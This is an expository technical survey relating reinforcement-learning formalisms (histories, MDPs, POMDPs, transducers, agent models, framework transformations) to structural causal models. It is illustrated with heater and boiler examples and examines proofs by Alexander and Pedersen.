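# Formalisms of agent and environment in reinforcement learning and their relation to causal models

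## Agents, environments and causal models in outline

Reinforcement learning studies how a system can learn which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. It divides the world into an agent and an environment, which exchange signals turn by turn. Causal modelling describes the world as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that sets its value, and works out what would happen if somebody changed one of the mechanisms. The two fields developed with almost no contact, as Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee point out in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even though both deal with the consequences of actions.

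An engineer can describe a thermostat as an agent that observes a temperature and switches a heater. The engineer can also draw a causal model with an arrow from the heater to the room's temperature, and use it to ask what happens when someone unplugs the heater. It is not obvious how to translate one description into the other.

### The interaction loop

Legg and Hutter (2006) give a simple model of the agent-environment loop in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. On each turn, the agent sends the environment an action from a finite set, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. One of their examples pairs the observation "cold" with a reward of 0.0, "warm" with 1.0, "hot" with 0.3 and "roasting" with 0.0. A heating controller given these rewards does best by keeping the room warm. The agent's goal is always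 to collect reward, so whoever defines the environment also decides what counts as success.

Legg and Hutter admit that it is a little awkward to put the reward in the environment, since the pain of touching something hot arises inside the body, which suggests that reward belongs to the agent. But an agent with full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever. They conclude that the most accurate picture would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent, but they include this system in the environment for convenience. When an analysis does not depend on the reward, one can treat it as part of the observation.

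A *history* is the finite sequence of actions and observations exchanged so far, written $h_t = a_1 o_1 \dots a_t o_t$ after $t$ turns. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each action after each history. An *environment* is a rule that gives a probability for each next observation after each history and action. (Some papers let the environment move first. The definitions barely change.)

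Learning needs no separate component here, because a controller that has learned from past mistakes is formally a function whose output differs after different histories. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, similarly describes the policies that come out of online learning algorithms as often dependent on the history and changing over time. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further and identifies the agent with the function from histories to action probabilities, so that "agent" and "policy" name the same thing. It requires only that the interface between agent and environment have at least two possible actions and at least one possible observation.

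A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ together fix a probability for every history. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, write it as a product with one factor for each action and one for each observation:

$$P(h_t \mid \pi, \mu) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\, \mu(o_k \mid h_{k-1} a_k)$$

Here $h_{k-1}$ is the part of the history before turn $k$, $\pi(\cdot)$ is the probability that the policy gives to an action, and $\mu(\cdot)$ is the probability that the environment gives to an observation. Suppose a controller first switches the heater on with probability 0.5, and the room then stays cold with probability 0.2. After a cold reading, the controller keeps the heater on with probability 0.9, and the room then turns warm with probability 0.7. The history "on, cold, on, warm" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063.

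The factors can be separated into two groups, and Armstrong and colleagues use this separation. The environment contributes 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, the probability of those two observations if someone had fixed both actions in advance. The policy contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the controller is replaced with one that always chooses "on", the policy's contribution becomes 1 and the environment's stays the same, so the history now has probability 0.14. One can therefore work out how a new policy would perform without describing the environment again.

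So far, each rule may depend on the entire past. The more familiar formalisms, such as Markov decision processes (MDPs), partially observable MDPs and transducers, either add assumptions about hidden or observed states or use no states.

### Structural causal models

The loop treats the environment as a single rule, while a structural causal model (SCM) divides it into separate mechanisms. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the standard definition, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An SCM contains *endogenous* variables, whose values the model explains, and *exogenous* variables, which come from outside the model and supply the randomness. Each endogenous variable has its own function, which computes its value from its direct causes and some of the exogenous variables. The model also includes a probability distribution over the exogenous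 variables. In the simplest case, no variable causes itself, even indirectly, so the values of the exogenous variables determine all the others.

Take one room on one evening, with a heater on an unreliable automatic switch. $H$ is 1 if the heater is on, and $T$ is the room's temperature in degrees. Three outside factors matter, all independent of one another, and nobody records any of them:

- $C = 1$ if the night is cold (probability 0.5)
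- $S = 1$ if the switch misfires (probability 0.1)
- $D = 1$ if a window lets in a draught (probability 0.2)

The switch turns the heater on when the night is cold and leaves it off when the night is mild, unless it misfires, in which case it does the opposite. The temperature follows

$$T = 18 - 8C + 5H - 2D$$

The graph of this model has an arrow from $H$ to $T$, because $H$ appears in the function for $T$. It also has a double-headed arrow between them, because the unrecorded weather enters both functions. Such an unrecorded common cause of an action and its outcome is called a *confounder*.

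An *intervention* replaces a variable's function and leaves every other function alone. A *hard* intervention replaces it with a constant. For example, pulling the plug every evening replaces the switch's rule with $H = 0$, written $do(H=0)$, and leaves the weather and the window unchanged. A *soft* intervention puts in another rule, such as a repaired switch that never misfires or a coin toss that decides each evening whether the heater runs. The room is at 10 degrees or below on 5% of evenings with the faulty switch, 0% with the repaired switch, 25% with the coin toss and 50% with the plug pulled.

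### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

How warm is the room with the heater off? The model has three answers, depending on what the question means.

The level of *seeing* involves only observations, such as a log of past evenings. In this log, the room averages 16.8 degrees on evenings with the heater off and only 15.4 on evenings with it on. A running heater is a sign of a colder room because nine out of ten evenings with the heater on are cold nights.

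Now suppose someone unplugs the heater every evening, whatever the weather. This kind of intervention is called *doing*. Half of those nights are cold, and the average temperature drops to 13.6 degrees. Forcing the heater on every evening gives an average of 18.6. The heater therefore adds five degrees, as in the equation for $T$, although the association in the log had the opposite sign.

The remaining answer concerns one particular evening, when the heater is on and the thermometer reads 15 degrees. We want to know what it would have read had the heater been off. The standard method has three steps, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the exogenous variables from the evidence. With the heater on, the four combinations of weather and window give 23, 21, 15 and 13 degrees,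 so a reading of 15 means a cold night and no draught. Action sets $H$ to 0. Prediction runs the equation again with the same weather and window, which gives 10 degrees. A *counterfactual* is a statement like this one, about the same run with the same noise but something else changed.

Usually the evidence is consistent with several settings of the noise, so the counterfactual answer is a probability. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an invented drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show. Among those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. If everyone were made to take it, 25% would survive, and if no one were allowed to, 40% would. Of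 the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it, but no experiment could measure this directly because those patients are already dead.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. In the heater example, a second model could have a coin toss set the heater, give the weather no role, and draw the temperature from the distributions the log shows for "on" and "off" evenings. This model fits the log perfectly, however many evenings the log covers. Yet it predicts 16.8 degrees after someone pulls the plug, while the original predicts 13.6, and nothing in the log favours either model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove that for almost all SCMs, in a precise mathematical sense, data from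 one level do not determine the answers at higher levels.

There are ways up, but each of them costs an experiment or an assumption. One can run the coin toss for real. The heater's state then has nothing to do with the weather, and the averages in the log become 18.6 and 13.6, the same as under intervention. Or one can record the weather and assume that it is the only common cause. Pearl gives the formula for this case, where $Z$ is the recorded common cause of $X$ and $Y$:

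$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\, P(Z=z)$$

With the heater off, cold nights average 9.6 degrees and mild nights 17.6. Weighting each by one half gives 13.6 degrees without anyone touching the plug. This result depends on the assumption, which in this graph cannot be tested from the log.

### The same room as a dynamical system

So far we have treated the evening as a single moment. A *dynamical system* is a state together with a rule for how the state changes over time. Given a starting state, the rule determines either one trajectory or a set of possible trajectories. The rule is often a set of differential equations, each giving the rate of change of one variable.

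Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, use a thermostat as an example. The state is the temperature plus whether the heater is on. The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off and cools by 0.1 degrees per unit of time. The heater may come on once the room is below 19 degrees, and must come on before the room falls below 18. While the heater is on, the room warms by 0.5 degrees per unit of time. The heater may switch off once the room is above 21, and must do so before the room goes above 22. If the heater always switches as soon as it can, the room settles into a cycle of about 24 units of time, with the heater on for 4 of them.

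*Causal models for dynamical systems* (2020) defines an intervention in this setting as replacing either a starting value or one of the differential equations. In the thermostat example, switching the heater on by hand at time 5 and off at time 7 gives a temperature of 19.2 degrees at time 20, compared with 18 if the heater stays off throughout.

With a thermostat, the heater changes the temperature and the temperature also sets the heater, so the causal graph contains a cycle. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on smart homes, draws a single arrow from heater to temperature and requires that no arrows lead back. In discrete time, the usual remedy, as *Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2024) describes it, is to copy every variable for every time step. Then $T_{t+1} = T_t - 0.1 + 0.6H_t$, each heater setting depends on an earlier temperature, and all the arrows point forward in time. In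 continuous time there is no next step to write an equation for, so the ordinary definition of an SCM needs extending.

### Translation and detection

These descriptions overlap but are not interchangeable, and converting one into another can lose information. Suppose an engineer turns the one-evening heater model into an environment, with on and off as actions and the temperature as the observation. The environment keeps the model's answer about doing, which is that switching the heater on leads to a reading of 15 with probability 0.4. But it holds only probabilities and omits the weather and the window, so it can't be used to work out that tonight's room would have been at 10 degrees. In the other direction, a plain SCM has no place for a goal, and it treats the switch's rule as one more mechanism, although replacing that rule looks much like choosing a policy.

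The interaction loop takes the agent as given. Someone draws the line between agent and environment before the mathematics starts, and any function from histories to action probabilities then qualifies as an agent, including one that always outputs "off". Legg and Hutter remark that the same framework, with the names changed, describes a controller and the plant it controls. *Discovering Agents* (2022) instead treats an agent as something to find in a causal model, by asking whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A finished thermostat fails this test, but the thermostat together with the process that designed it passes, since designers who knew that the heater worked differently would have built something else.

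Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on a *reference frame*: where one draws the boundary, which variables one models, what counts as a meaningful goal and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. On a generous reading, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. Their argument is philosophical and comes without a formal proof. If it is right, detecting an agent always requires some input from the observer, and the question is how much. A real thermostat is also an *embedded agent*, since it is part of the room it heats and warms and cools with it, but the agent-environment loop places it outside the environment.

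## How reinforcement learning defines agents and environments

An environment whose response can depend on the entire past is easy to define but hard to compute with, so most work in reinforcement learning makes further assumptions, usually that the environment has a state.

### Four definitions of an environment

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. The agent sees the state at every step. Under the Markov assumption, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Most authors add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. *General agents contain world models* (2025) calls an MDP without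 the reward and the discount a *controlled Markov process*.

The Markov assumption makes it possible to prove strong theorems, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). For example, every finite MDP with discounted rewards has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, and dynamic programming can compute it.

In a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), the agent sees an observation instead of the state. A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$ and a function $Z(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

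A *history-based environment*, the kind used in the interaction loop, has no state at all. In symbols, it is a function

$$e : \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all histories and $\Delta(\mathcal{O})$ is the set of probability distributions over observations. MDPs and POMDPs are special cases, as *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* notes. Legg and Hutter add the restriction that a computer program must be able to calculate the probabilities. An environment that tosses coins passes, because the program only has to output "one half" and doesn't have to predict the tosses.

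A *transducer* is a system described only by how its outputs depend, with some probability, on its earlier inputs and outputs. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, split this idea in two. Their *interface* is the view from outside: for every sequence of actions, it gives a probability distribution over sequences of outcomes, and outcomes up to a given turn cannot depend on later actions. They keep the word "transducer" for a machine that could produce this behaviour. The machine has memory states, a distribution over its starting state, and a kernel $\kappa(y, s' \mid a, s)$, which is the probability that the machine outputs $y$ and moves to memory state $s'$ when it is in state $s$ and receives input $a$. A POMDP is a transducer whose kernel has the form

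$$\kappa(o, s' \mid a, s) = P(s' \mid s, a)\, Z(o \mid s', a)$$

An MDP is a transducer whose latest outcome can serve as its memory. A row of slot machines with fixed odds needs no memory, so one memory state is enough. An agent also fits the definition of a transducer, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs.

### A boiler with a hidden state

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) uses a POMDP with two hidden states, two actions and two observations. Suppose the hidden state is whether a boiler in a locked cellar is lit or out. The action "restart" leaves the boiler lit with probability 0.5, regardless of its previous state, and "hold" leaves its state unchanged. After each action the agent reads a thermometer, which shows "warm" with probability 0.8 if the boiler is lit and 0.2 if it is out. A warm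 reading earns a reward of 1 and a cold one earns nothing.

If the agent restarts and then holds, the probability of two warm readings is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34. The latest reading is not a Markov state, because the probability that a hold gives another warm reading also depends on earlier readings. It is 0.68 after a restart and one warm reading, and 0.76 after a restart and two warm readings. An MDP therefore needs something other than the latest reading as its state.

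**History as state.** The simplest choice of state is the whole history. From history $h$, action $a$ leads to the longer history $hao$ with probability $e(o \mid h, a)$, and the agent always knows which history it is in. Rosas and colleagues prove that every interface has a transducer of this kind, which preserves the probabilities of histories and the value of every policy. But no state occurs twice, so an agent cannot learn about a state by returning to it. The number of states also grows quickly. The boiler has two hidden states but more than a million possible histories after ten turns.

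**Belief as state.** A *belief state* is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the history so far. After each action $a$ and observation $o$, the agent updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \kappa(o, s' \mid a, s)\, b(s)$$

where $N$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the boiler, a restart sets the odds to even, each warm reading multiplies the odds that the boiler is lit by four, and each cold reading divides them by four. The belief therefore depends on a single whole number $k$, the number of warm readings minus the number of cold ones since the last restart. The odds are $4^k$ to 1, so the probability that the boiler is lit is 0.8 at $k = 1$, 0.94 at $k = 2$ and 0.98 at $k = 3$.

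The result is an ordinary MDP whose states are the integers. A hold moves $k$ up or down by one, and a restart moves it to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected reward and the next belief depend on the history only through $k$, so the best policy for this MDP does as well as any policy that uses the full history. It holds when $k$ is positive and restarts when $k$ is negative. At zero the two actions are equally good, since a restart has the same effect as holding a boiler that is equally likely to be lit or unlit. Eventually a restart lights the boiler and its warm readings stay ahead for good. From then on 80% of readings are warm, which is the most any policy could achieve.

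The boiler has two hidden states, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs about them, because another hold can always add more evidence. The belief model also no longer records which hidden state the boiler was in, so two warm readings from an unlit boiler and two from a lit one count as the same run.

**Hidden state discarded.** The last option is to keep only the function $e$ and discard the boiler's hidden state. One can still recover a compact set of states by grouping histories that give the same probabilities of future observations for every possible sequence of future actions. In reinforcement learning, this idea is called *predictive state representations*, and the future actions and observations it compares are called "tests". For the boiler, the method gives the whole numbers again, since different values of $k$ give different probabilities of a warm reading.

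Rosas and colleagues prove that this is the smallest *predictive* model, meaning one whose state holds no information about the future beyond what the past supplies. Any belief model reduces to it when states that behave alike are merged. Models that are not predictive can be smaller, and here the predictive model is infinitely larger than the original POMDP. The POMDP's two hidden states cannot be reduced to one. Under a hold, the chance of a warm reading is 0.8 from one state and 0.2 from the other, so the vectors (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.2) are linearly independent, and a theorem that Rosas and colleagues cite then rules out any transducer with fewer states. In general, no known algorithm finds the smallest transducer for an interface. Allowing some "probabilities" to be negative can give a smaller model, but then nobody can simulate or interpret its hidden states.

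The hidden states cannot be recovered from the probabilities of readings, because a different mechanism can produce the same probabilities. Suppose a machine replaces the boiler with a counter that holds $k$. It draws a warm reading with the probability for $k$, then moves the counter up or down according to the reading. For every sequence of actions, this machine and the boiler give the same probabilities of readings. But each reading changes what the machine does next, while readings have no effect on the boiler. If the thermometer were stuck at "warm" and its readings still fed the counter, the counter would climb, but the boiler would not change its behavior. Rosas and colleagues similarly distinguish physical processes, which continue regardless of what the agent observes, from epistemic ones such as beliefs, which observations update.

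The set of beliefs is infinite because it covers every sequence of actions the agent might take. Baltieri and colleagues couple their environment to a controller that restarts, holds once, sometimes holds a second time and then restarts again. The controller never holds more than twice in a row, so the joint behaviour of the two needs only five states. An environment model restricted to the actions this controller might take also has five states, plus a sixth for actions the controller never takes at that point. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact model learned from an agent's own records may therefore describe the agent and the environment together, and fail when used to answer questions about other actions.

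### The agent as a function and as a machine

An agent defined as a function from histories is the counterpart of a history-based environment. The function does not specify how the agent arrives at its actions. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* proves that any agent can be described as if it were switching, from one history to the next, among a set of other policies that does not include the agent itself, and that there are infinitely many such sets. An engineer may know that a program is searching through the weights of a neural network, but no one could establish this from the function alone.

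The alternative is to define the agent as a machine with internal states. In *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (2025), an agent is a *finite-state controller*. It stores information about past observations in a finite set of internal states, and after observation $y$ it moves from internal state $g$ to internal state $h$ with probability $\omega(h \mid \phi, g, y)$. Learning adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of this memory and the parameters that govern the choice of actions to maximize long-run average reward. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) defines an agent with a *bounded representation* as one with a finite set of internal states such that, for every history, some internal state gives the same action probabilities as a given function from histories.

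The boiler example shows how much the bound reduces performance. A controller keeps a counter that starts at 0, rises by one after each warm reading and falls by one after each cold reading, but never goes below 0 or above a limit. The controller restarts the boiler when the counter is at 0 and holds otherwise. With a limit of 1, it reacts only to the latest reading, and on average 68% of its readings are warm. This rises to 76% with a limit of 2, 79% with a limit of 3, and the optimum of 80% with no limit.

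No controller with finite memory reaches 80%. If it keeps restarting the boiler from time to time, it sometimes puts out a lit one. If it eventually holds for good, it does so after a finite run of readings, which an unlit boiler could also have produced. So even in an environment with two hidden states, no finite machine can match the best agent, if an agent is defined as a function from histories.

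Converting a machine into a function discards information about the machine's internal states. Take an agent that privately tosses a coin before the first turn, then plays "on" forever if it lands heads and "off" forever if it lands tails. As a machine, it has two internal states, one for each side of the coin. As a function from histories, it plays "on" with probability 0.5 on the first turn and then repeats its own last action, so the description no longer includes the coin. To convert a function into a machine, Baltieri and colleagues group histories after which the agent would respond in the same way to every possible sequence of future observations. The result, which they call the *canonical agent model*, is the smallest machine of its kind for that behaviour.

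In *Three Dogmas*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue that reinforcement learning has standard mathematical models of environments, namely the MDP and its relatives, but no agreed model of an agent. Q-learning, a popular algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, is only one example of how an agent might work, so it cannot serve as a general model. They think this gap makes it hard even to say precisely what separates "model-based" from "model-free" agents, and leaves the field's usual mathematics unable to express questions about limited resources or about where an agent ends and its environment begins.

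They call this focus on environments the first dogma. The second is treating learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop, when it could also be endless adaptation. The third is the hypothesis that reward can express every goal. They ask only that this hypothesis be treated with more care, because of a theorem by the computer scientist Michael Bowling and colleagues. The theorem shows that a reward function that depends on the current situation can represent a set of preferences only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that any two outcomes be comparable, which excludes the preferences of someone who believes that happiness and justice cannot be compared.

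The canonical agent model partly answers the complaint, because every agent now has a standard description, as every environment does. But the MDP became useful by excluding the many environments that violate the Markov assumption, on which its theorems depend. The canonical agent model excludes nothing, not even a controller that always outputs "off", which it describes with a single state. A finite-state controller model does exclude some agents, but only by limiting memory, which does not define what makes something an agent. Abel and colleagues note that several proposals for a standard agent exist and agree on many points, and they leave the choice among them open.

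### Moving agents between frameworks

The formalisms also differ in how they score an agent. Legg and Hutter give an example where the reward on each turn equals the agent's previous action, 0 or 1. One agent tosses a coin every turn. Another plays 0 for the first 100 turns, then 1 until turn 5,000, and tosses a coin from then on. The coin-tosser does better in the short run, the other agent does better in the medium run, and both earn at the same rate in the long run. Discounting gives early rewards more weight in the score. Legg and Hutter prefer to add up the rewards without discounting and admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

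Authors usually treat such choices as harmless, and Alexander and Pedersen examine when they are in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*. They define a *framework* as a triple $(A, E, V)$, where $A$ is a set of agents, $E$ is a set of environments, and $V$ is a function that gives each agent $\pi$ in each environment $\mu$ an expected total reward $V(\pi, \mu)$.

Suppose a laboratory has built agents for one framework, and a customer's environments belong to another. The agents have to be converted forward into the customer's framework. To check the conversion, one also needs to carry each of the customer's environments back into the laboratory's framework, where the original agents can run. A *transformation* from $(A, E, V)$ to $(A', E', V')$ therefore consists of two maps, one taking each agent $\pi$ in $A$ to an agent $\pi^*$ in $A'$, and the other taking each environment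 $\mu$ in $E'$ to an environment $\mu_*$ in $E$. The pair must be *faithful*, which means that for all agents $\pi$ and $\rho$ in $A$ and every $\mu$ in $E'$,

$$V'(\pi^*, \mu) < V'(\rho^*, \mu) \iff V(\pi, \mu_*) < V(\rho, \mu_*)$$

Two further conditions exclude trivial transformations. At least one environment must give two converted agents different scores, and at least one converted agent must score differently in two environments. Without these conditions, a map that turned every agent into the same agent could qualify. A change of units is a harmless example of a transformation. If one framework allows all whole-number rewards and another allows only even ones, doubling and halving the rewards gives transformations in both directions.

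Note that a transformation keeps the order of agents in each environment, but says nothing yet about which agent is more intelligent overall. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence takes a weighted sum over all environments, and Alexander and Pedersen could not prove their result for it. They hold an election instead. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents scores higher in it, or for a tie, and an *ultrafilter* decides which sets of voters count as a majority. It has to satisfy four axioms:

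- The empty set is not a majority.
- Adding voters to a majority leaves it a majority.
- If a set is not a majority, the remaining voters are.
- The voters common to two majorities are also a majority.

The last axiom keeps the verdicts consistent, though it looks odd because two ordinary majorities may share only a single voter. If one majority ranks $\rho$ above $\pi$ and another ranks $\sigma$ above $\rho$, the voters in both rank $\sigma$ above $\pi$, and their agreement should be enough to rank $\sigma$ above $\pi$ overall. But the axiom also means that with finitely many environments, an ultrafilter always has a dictator, one environment whose vote decides every election. Some ultrafilters on infinitely many environments have no dictator.

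Alexander and Pedersen prove that a transformation preserves these verdicts. An ultrafilter on the customer's environments yields one on the laboratory's environments, made up of the image of each majority under the map $\mu \mapsto \mu_*$ and every set containing such an image. With these two ultrafilters, $\rho$ is at least as intelligent as $\pi$ in the laboratory exactly when $\rho^*$ is at least as intelligent as $\pi^*$ for the customer. The proof is short because faithfulness means that each customer environment $\mu$ votes the same way as the laboratory environment $\mu_*$. The theorem does not guarantee the same verdicts if the laboratory uses a different ultrafilter.

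### Deterministic and stochastic frameworks

Alexander and Pedersen apply this to four frameworks that differ only in whether agents and environments are each deterministic or stochastic. All four share the same finite sets of actions and percepts (a percept is an observation with a reward). Rewards are whole numbers and are not discounted, and environments are allowed only if every agent's expected total reward converges.

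There are twelve possible transformations, and Alexander and Pedersen find that five exist. A deterministic agent is a stochastic one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so agents can move forward from a deterministic framework to a stochastic one. The same holds for environments, but these travel backwards, so it is the destination that may have deterministic environments while the source has stochastic ones. The framework with deterministic agents and stochastic environments therefore has transformations to all three others. The framework with stochastic agents and deterministic environments receives one from each of the others. (The theorem's own statement has the labels of these two frameworks swapped, but the proofs give the directions described here.)

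To show that other transformations are impossible, Alexander and Pedersen use mixtures. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) shows how to mix agents so that, in every environment, the mixture's expected reward is the weighted average of the originals' expected rewards. The agent that tosses one private coin before the first turn is a mixture of this kind. It matters that the coin is tossed only once. In an environment that pays 1 if the first two actions are both "on", the agent that always plays "on" earns 1, the one that always plays "off" earns 0, and the mixture earns 0.5 on average. An agent that tossed a new coin each turn would earn 0.25. Written as a function from histories, the mixture of $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

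$$\pi(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, P^{\pi_i}(ha)}{\sum_i w_i\, P^{\pi_i}(h)}$$

where $P^{\pi_i}(h)$ is the probability that $\pi_i$ would take the actions in $h$ if it received the percepts in $h$. This is again Bayes' rule, here applied to the question of which agent the coin selected.

There is no transformation from the framework where everything is stochastic to the one where everything is deterministic. Suppose there were one. Some deterministic environment $\mu$ must give two converted agents different scores, say with $\pi^*$ scoring below $\rho^*$. By faithfulness, $\pi$ scores below $\rho$ in $\mu_*$. If we mix $\pi$ and $\rho$, giving $\rho$ a weight $\alpha$, the mixture's score in $\mu_*$ rises strictly with $\alpha$, so infinitely many mixtures score between any two others. Faithfulness requires the converted mixtures to have scores in the same strict order in $\mu$. But a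 deterministic agent's total reward in a deterministic environment is a whole number, and only finitely many whole numbers lie between any two, so the converted mixtures cannot keep that order.

A parallel proof, which mixes two environments instead of two agents, is meant to show that no transformation leads from the fully deterministic framework to the fully stochastic one. It takes one converted agent whose score differs between two stochastic environments, mixes the environments, and concludes that the original agent's scores in the deterministic counterparts must differ in the same direction. The proof has a gap because this conclusion compares one agent across two environments, while the definition of faithfulness only compares two agents within one environment.

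The gap matters because the definition as written allows a counterexample. The counterexample fixes an opening percept with reward 0. It converts each deterministic agent that responds to this percept with "on" into the agent that always plays "on", and every other deterministic agent into the one that always plays "off". It also maps each stochastic environment to a deterministic one that begins with the chosen percept. If the "on" agent scores higher in the stochastic environment, the deterministic one gives a reward of 1 for an opening "on" and nothing afterwards. If the "off" agent scores higher, it gives a reward of 1 for any other opening action. If they tie, it never gives a reward. This preserves every comparison between two agents in one environment and satisfies both conditions against empty cases. The conversion is still useless, since it ignores everything about an agent except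 one action. The theorem about elections applies to it nonetheless, but the mapping produces only three deterministic environments, so one of them determines every verdict.

A natural fix is to also require that a transformation preserve the order of a single agent's scores across environments. The five transformations that exist meet this condition because they leave every score unchanged, and adding it makes the proof about mixed environments valid. The table shows the results, with the agent type before the slash and the environment type after it.

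| From | To deterministic / deterministic | To deterministic / stochastic | To stochastic / deterministic | To stochastic / stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic / deterministic | – | only ruled out by the extra condition | yes | only ruled out by the extra condition |
| deterministic / stochastic | yes | – | yes | yes |
| stochastic / deterministic | no | no | – | only ruled out by the extra condition |
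| stochastic / stochastic | no | no | yes | – |

Alexander and Pedersen say that some of their proofs depend on whole-number rewards and that they do not know whether the results hold for fractions. With a small change, the proofs also work for fractions. Because there are only finitely many percepts, the rewards have a common denominator. For example, Legg and Hutter's heating rewards of 0, 0.3 and 1 are all multiples of 0.1. The total rewards in the deterministic framework are then multiples of one fixed fraction, so only finitely many lie between any two, as with whole numbers.

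The four plain "no" entries, which concern converting stochastic agents into deterministic ones, require no assumption about the size of rewards. In a deterministic environment that gives no reward after a fixed number of turns, a deterministic agent's total reward can take only finitely many values, so by the mixture argument all the converted agents must receive the same total. But if two deterministic agents act differently in response to the same percepts, some such environment leads them to that point and rewards only one of them. The converted agents must therefore all behave alike, which the definition forbids. The argument also works for irrational or discounted rewards.

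The three entries that depend on the extra condition are less robust, and at least one of them fails with discounting. If the discount factor is at least one half, the discounted sum of a stream of 0s and 1s can take any value in some interval. A deterministic environment can then respond to an opening "on" with a stream whose total reflects the "on" agent's expected reward in the stochastic environment, and to any other opening action with a stream that does the same for the "off" agent. If the same increasing function converts expected rewards to totals in every environment, this improved version of the counterexample also preserves the order across environments, so the fully deterministic framework has a transformation to the fully stochastic one.

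Randomness in the agent thus matters however one counts the rewards, while the importance of randomness in the environment can depend on whether future rewards are discounted. Alexander and Pedersen note that most theoretical papers assume that both are stochastic, but in practice many agents and environments are deterministic programs that use pseudo-random numbers.

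## Writing a decision process as a causal model

So far, the boiler example specifies only probabilities for restarts and thermometer readings. An SCM needs functions and noise instead. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) shows how to convert any POMDP into an SCM.

### The construction

Start by unrolling the process in time, so that every turn $t$ has its own action $A_t$, hidden state $S_t$ and observation $O_t$. Then replace each probability with a function of the variable's direct causes and a noise variable of its own. The noise is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of all the other noise. To build the function, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per outcome, each as long as the outcome is probable, and output the outcome whose segment contains the noise. For the boiler, this gives

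$$S_t = \begin{cases} S_{t-1} & \text{if } A_t = \text{hold} \\ \text{lit} & \text{if } A_t = \text{restart and } U^S_t < 0.5 \\ \text{out} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$O_t = \begin{cases} \text{warm} & \text{if } S_t = \text{lit and } U^O_t < 0.8 \\ \text{warm} & \text{if } S_t = \text{out and } U^O_t < 0.2 \\ \text{cold} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The starting state and the reward get functions of the same kind. The policy becomes the function that sets the action,

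$$A_t = f_\pi(H_{t-1}, U^A_t)$$

where $H_{t-1}$ is the history before turn $t$. Running another policy $\rho$ means replacing $f_\pi$ with $f_\rho$ on every turn and leaving the other functions alone, which is a soft intervention. Fixing all the actions in advance is the special case of a hard one.

To check that the SCM reproduces the POMDP, take a complete run, hidden states included. Each variable takes its value in the run exactly when its noise lands in the right segment, and the length of that segment is the corresponding probability in the POMDP. Because the noise variables are independent, the lengths multiply:

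$$P(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\, P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)\, Z(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Adding this up over the hidden states gives the probability of the history, so the two models agree on it. For example, with a restart followed by a hold, two warm readings require either $U^S_1$ below 0.5 and both values of $U^O$ below 0.8, or $U^S_1$ above 0.5 and both values of $U^O$ below 0.2. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34, as in the POMDP. Changing the policy changes only the factors $\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$, in the same way in both models, so the models agree under every policy. Other functions would give the same probabilities, and the choice among them matters only for counterfactuals.

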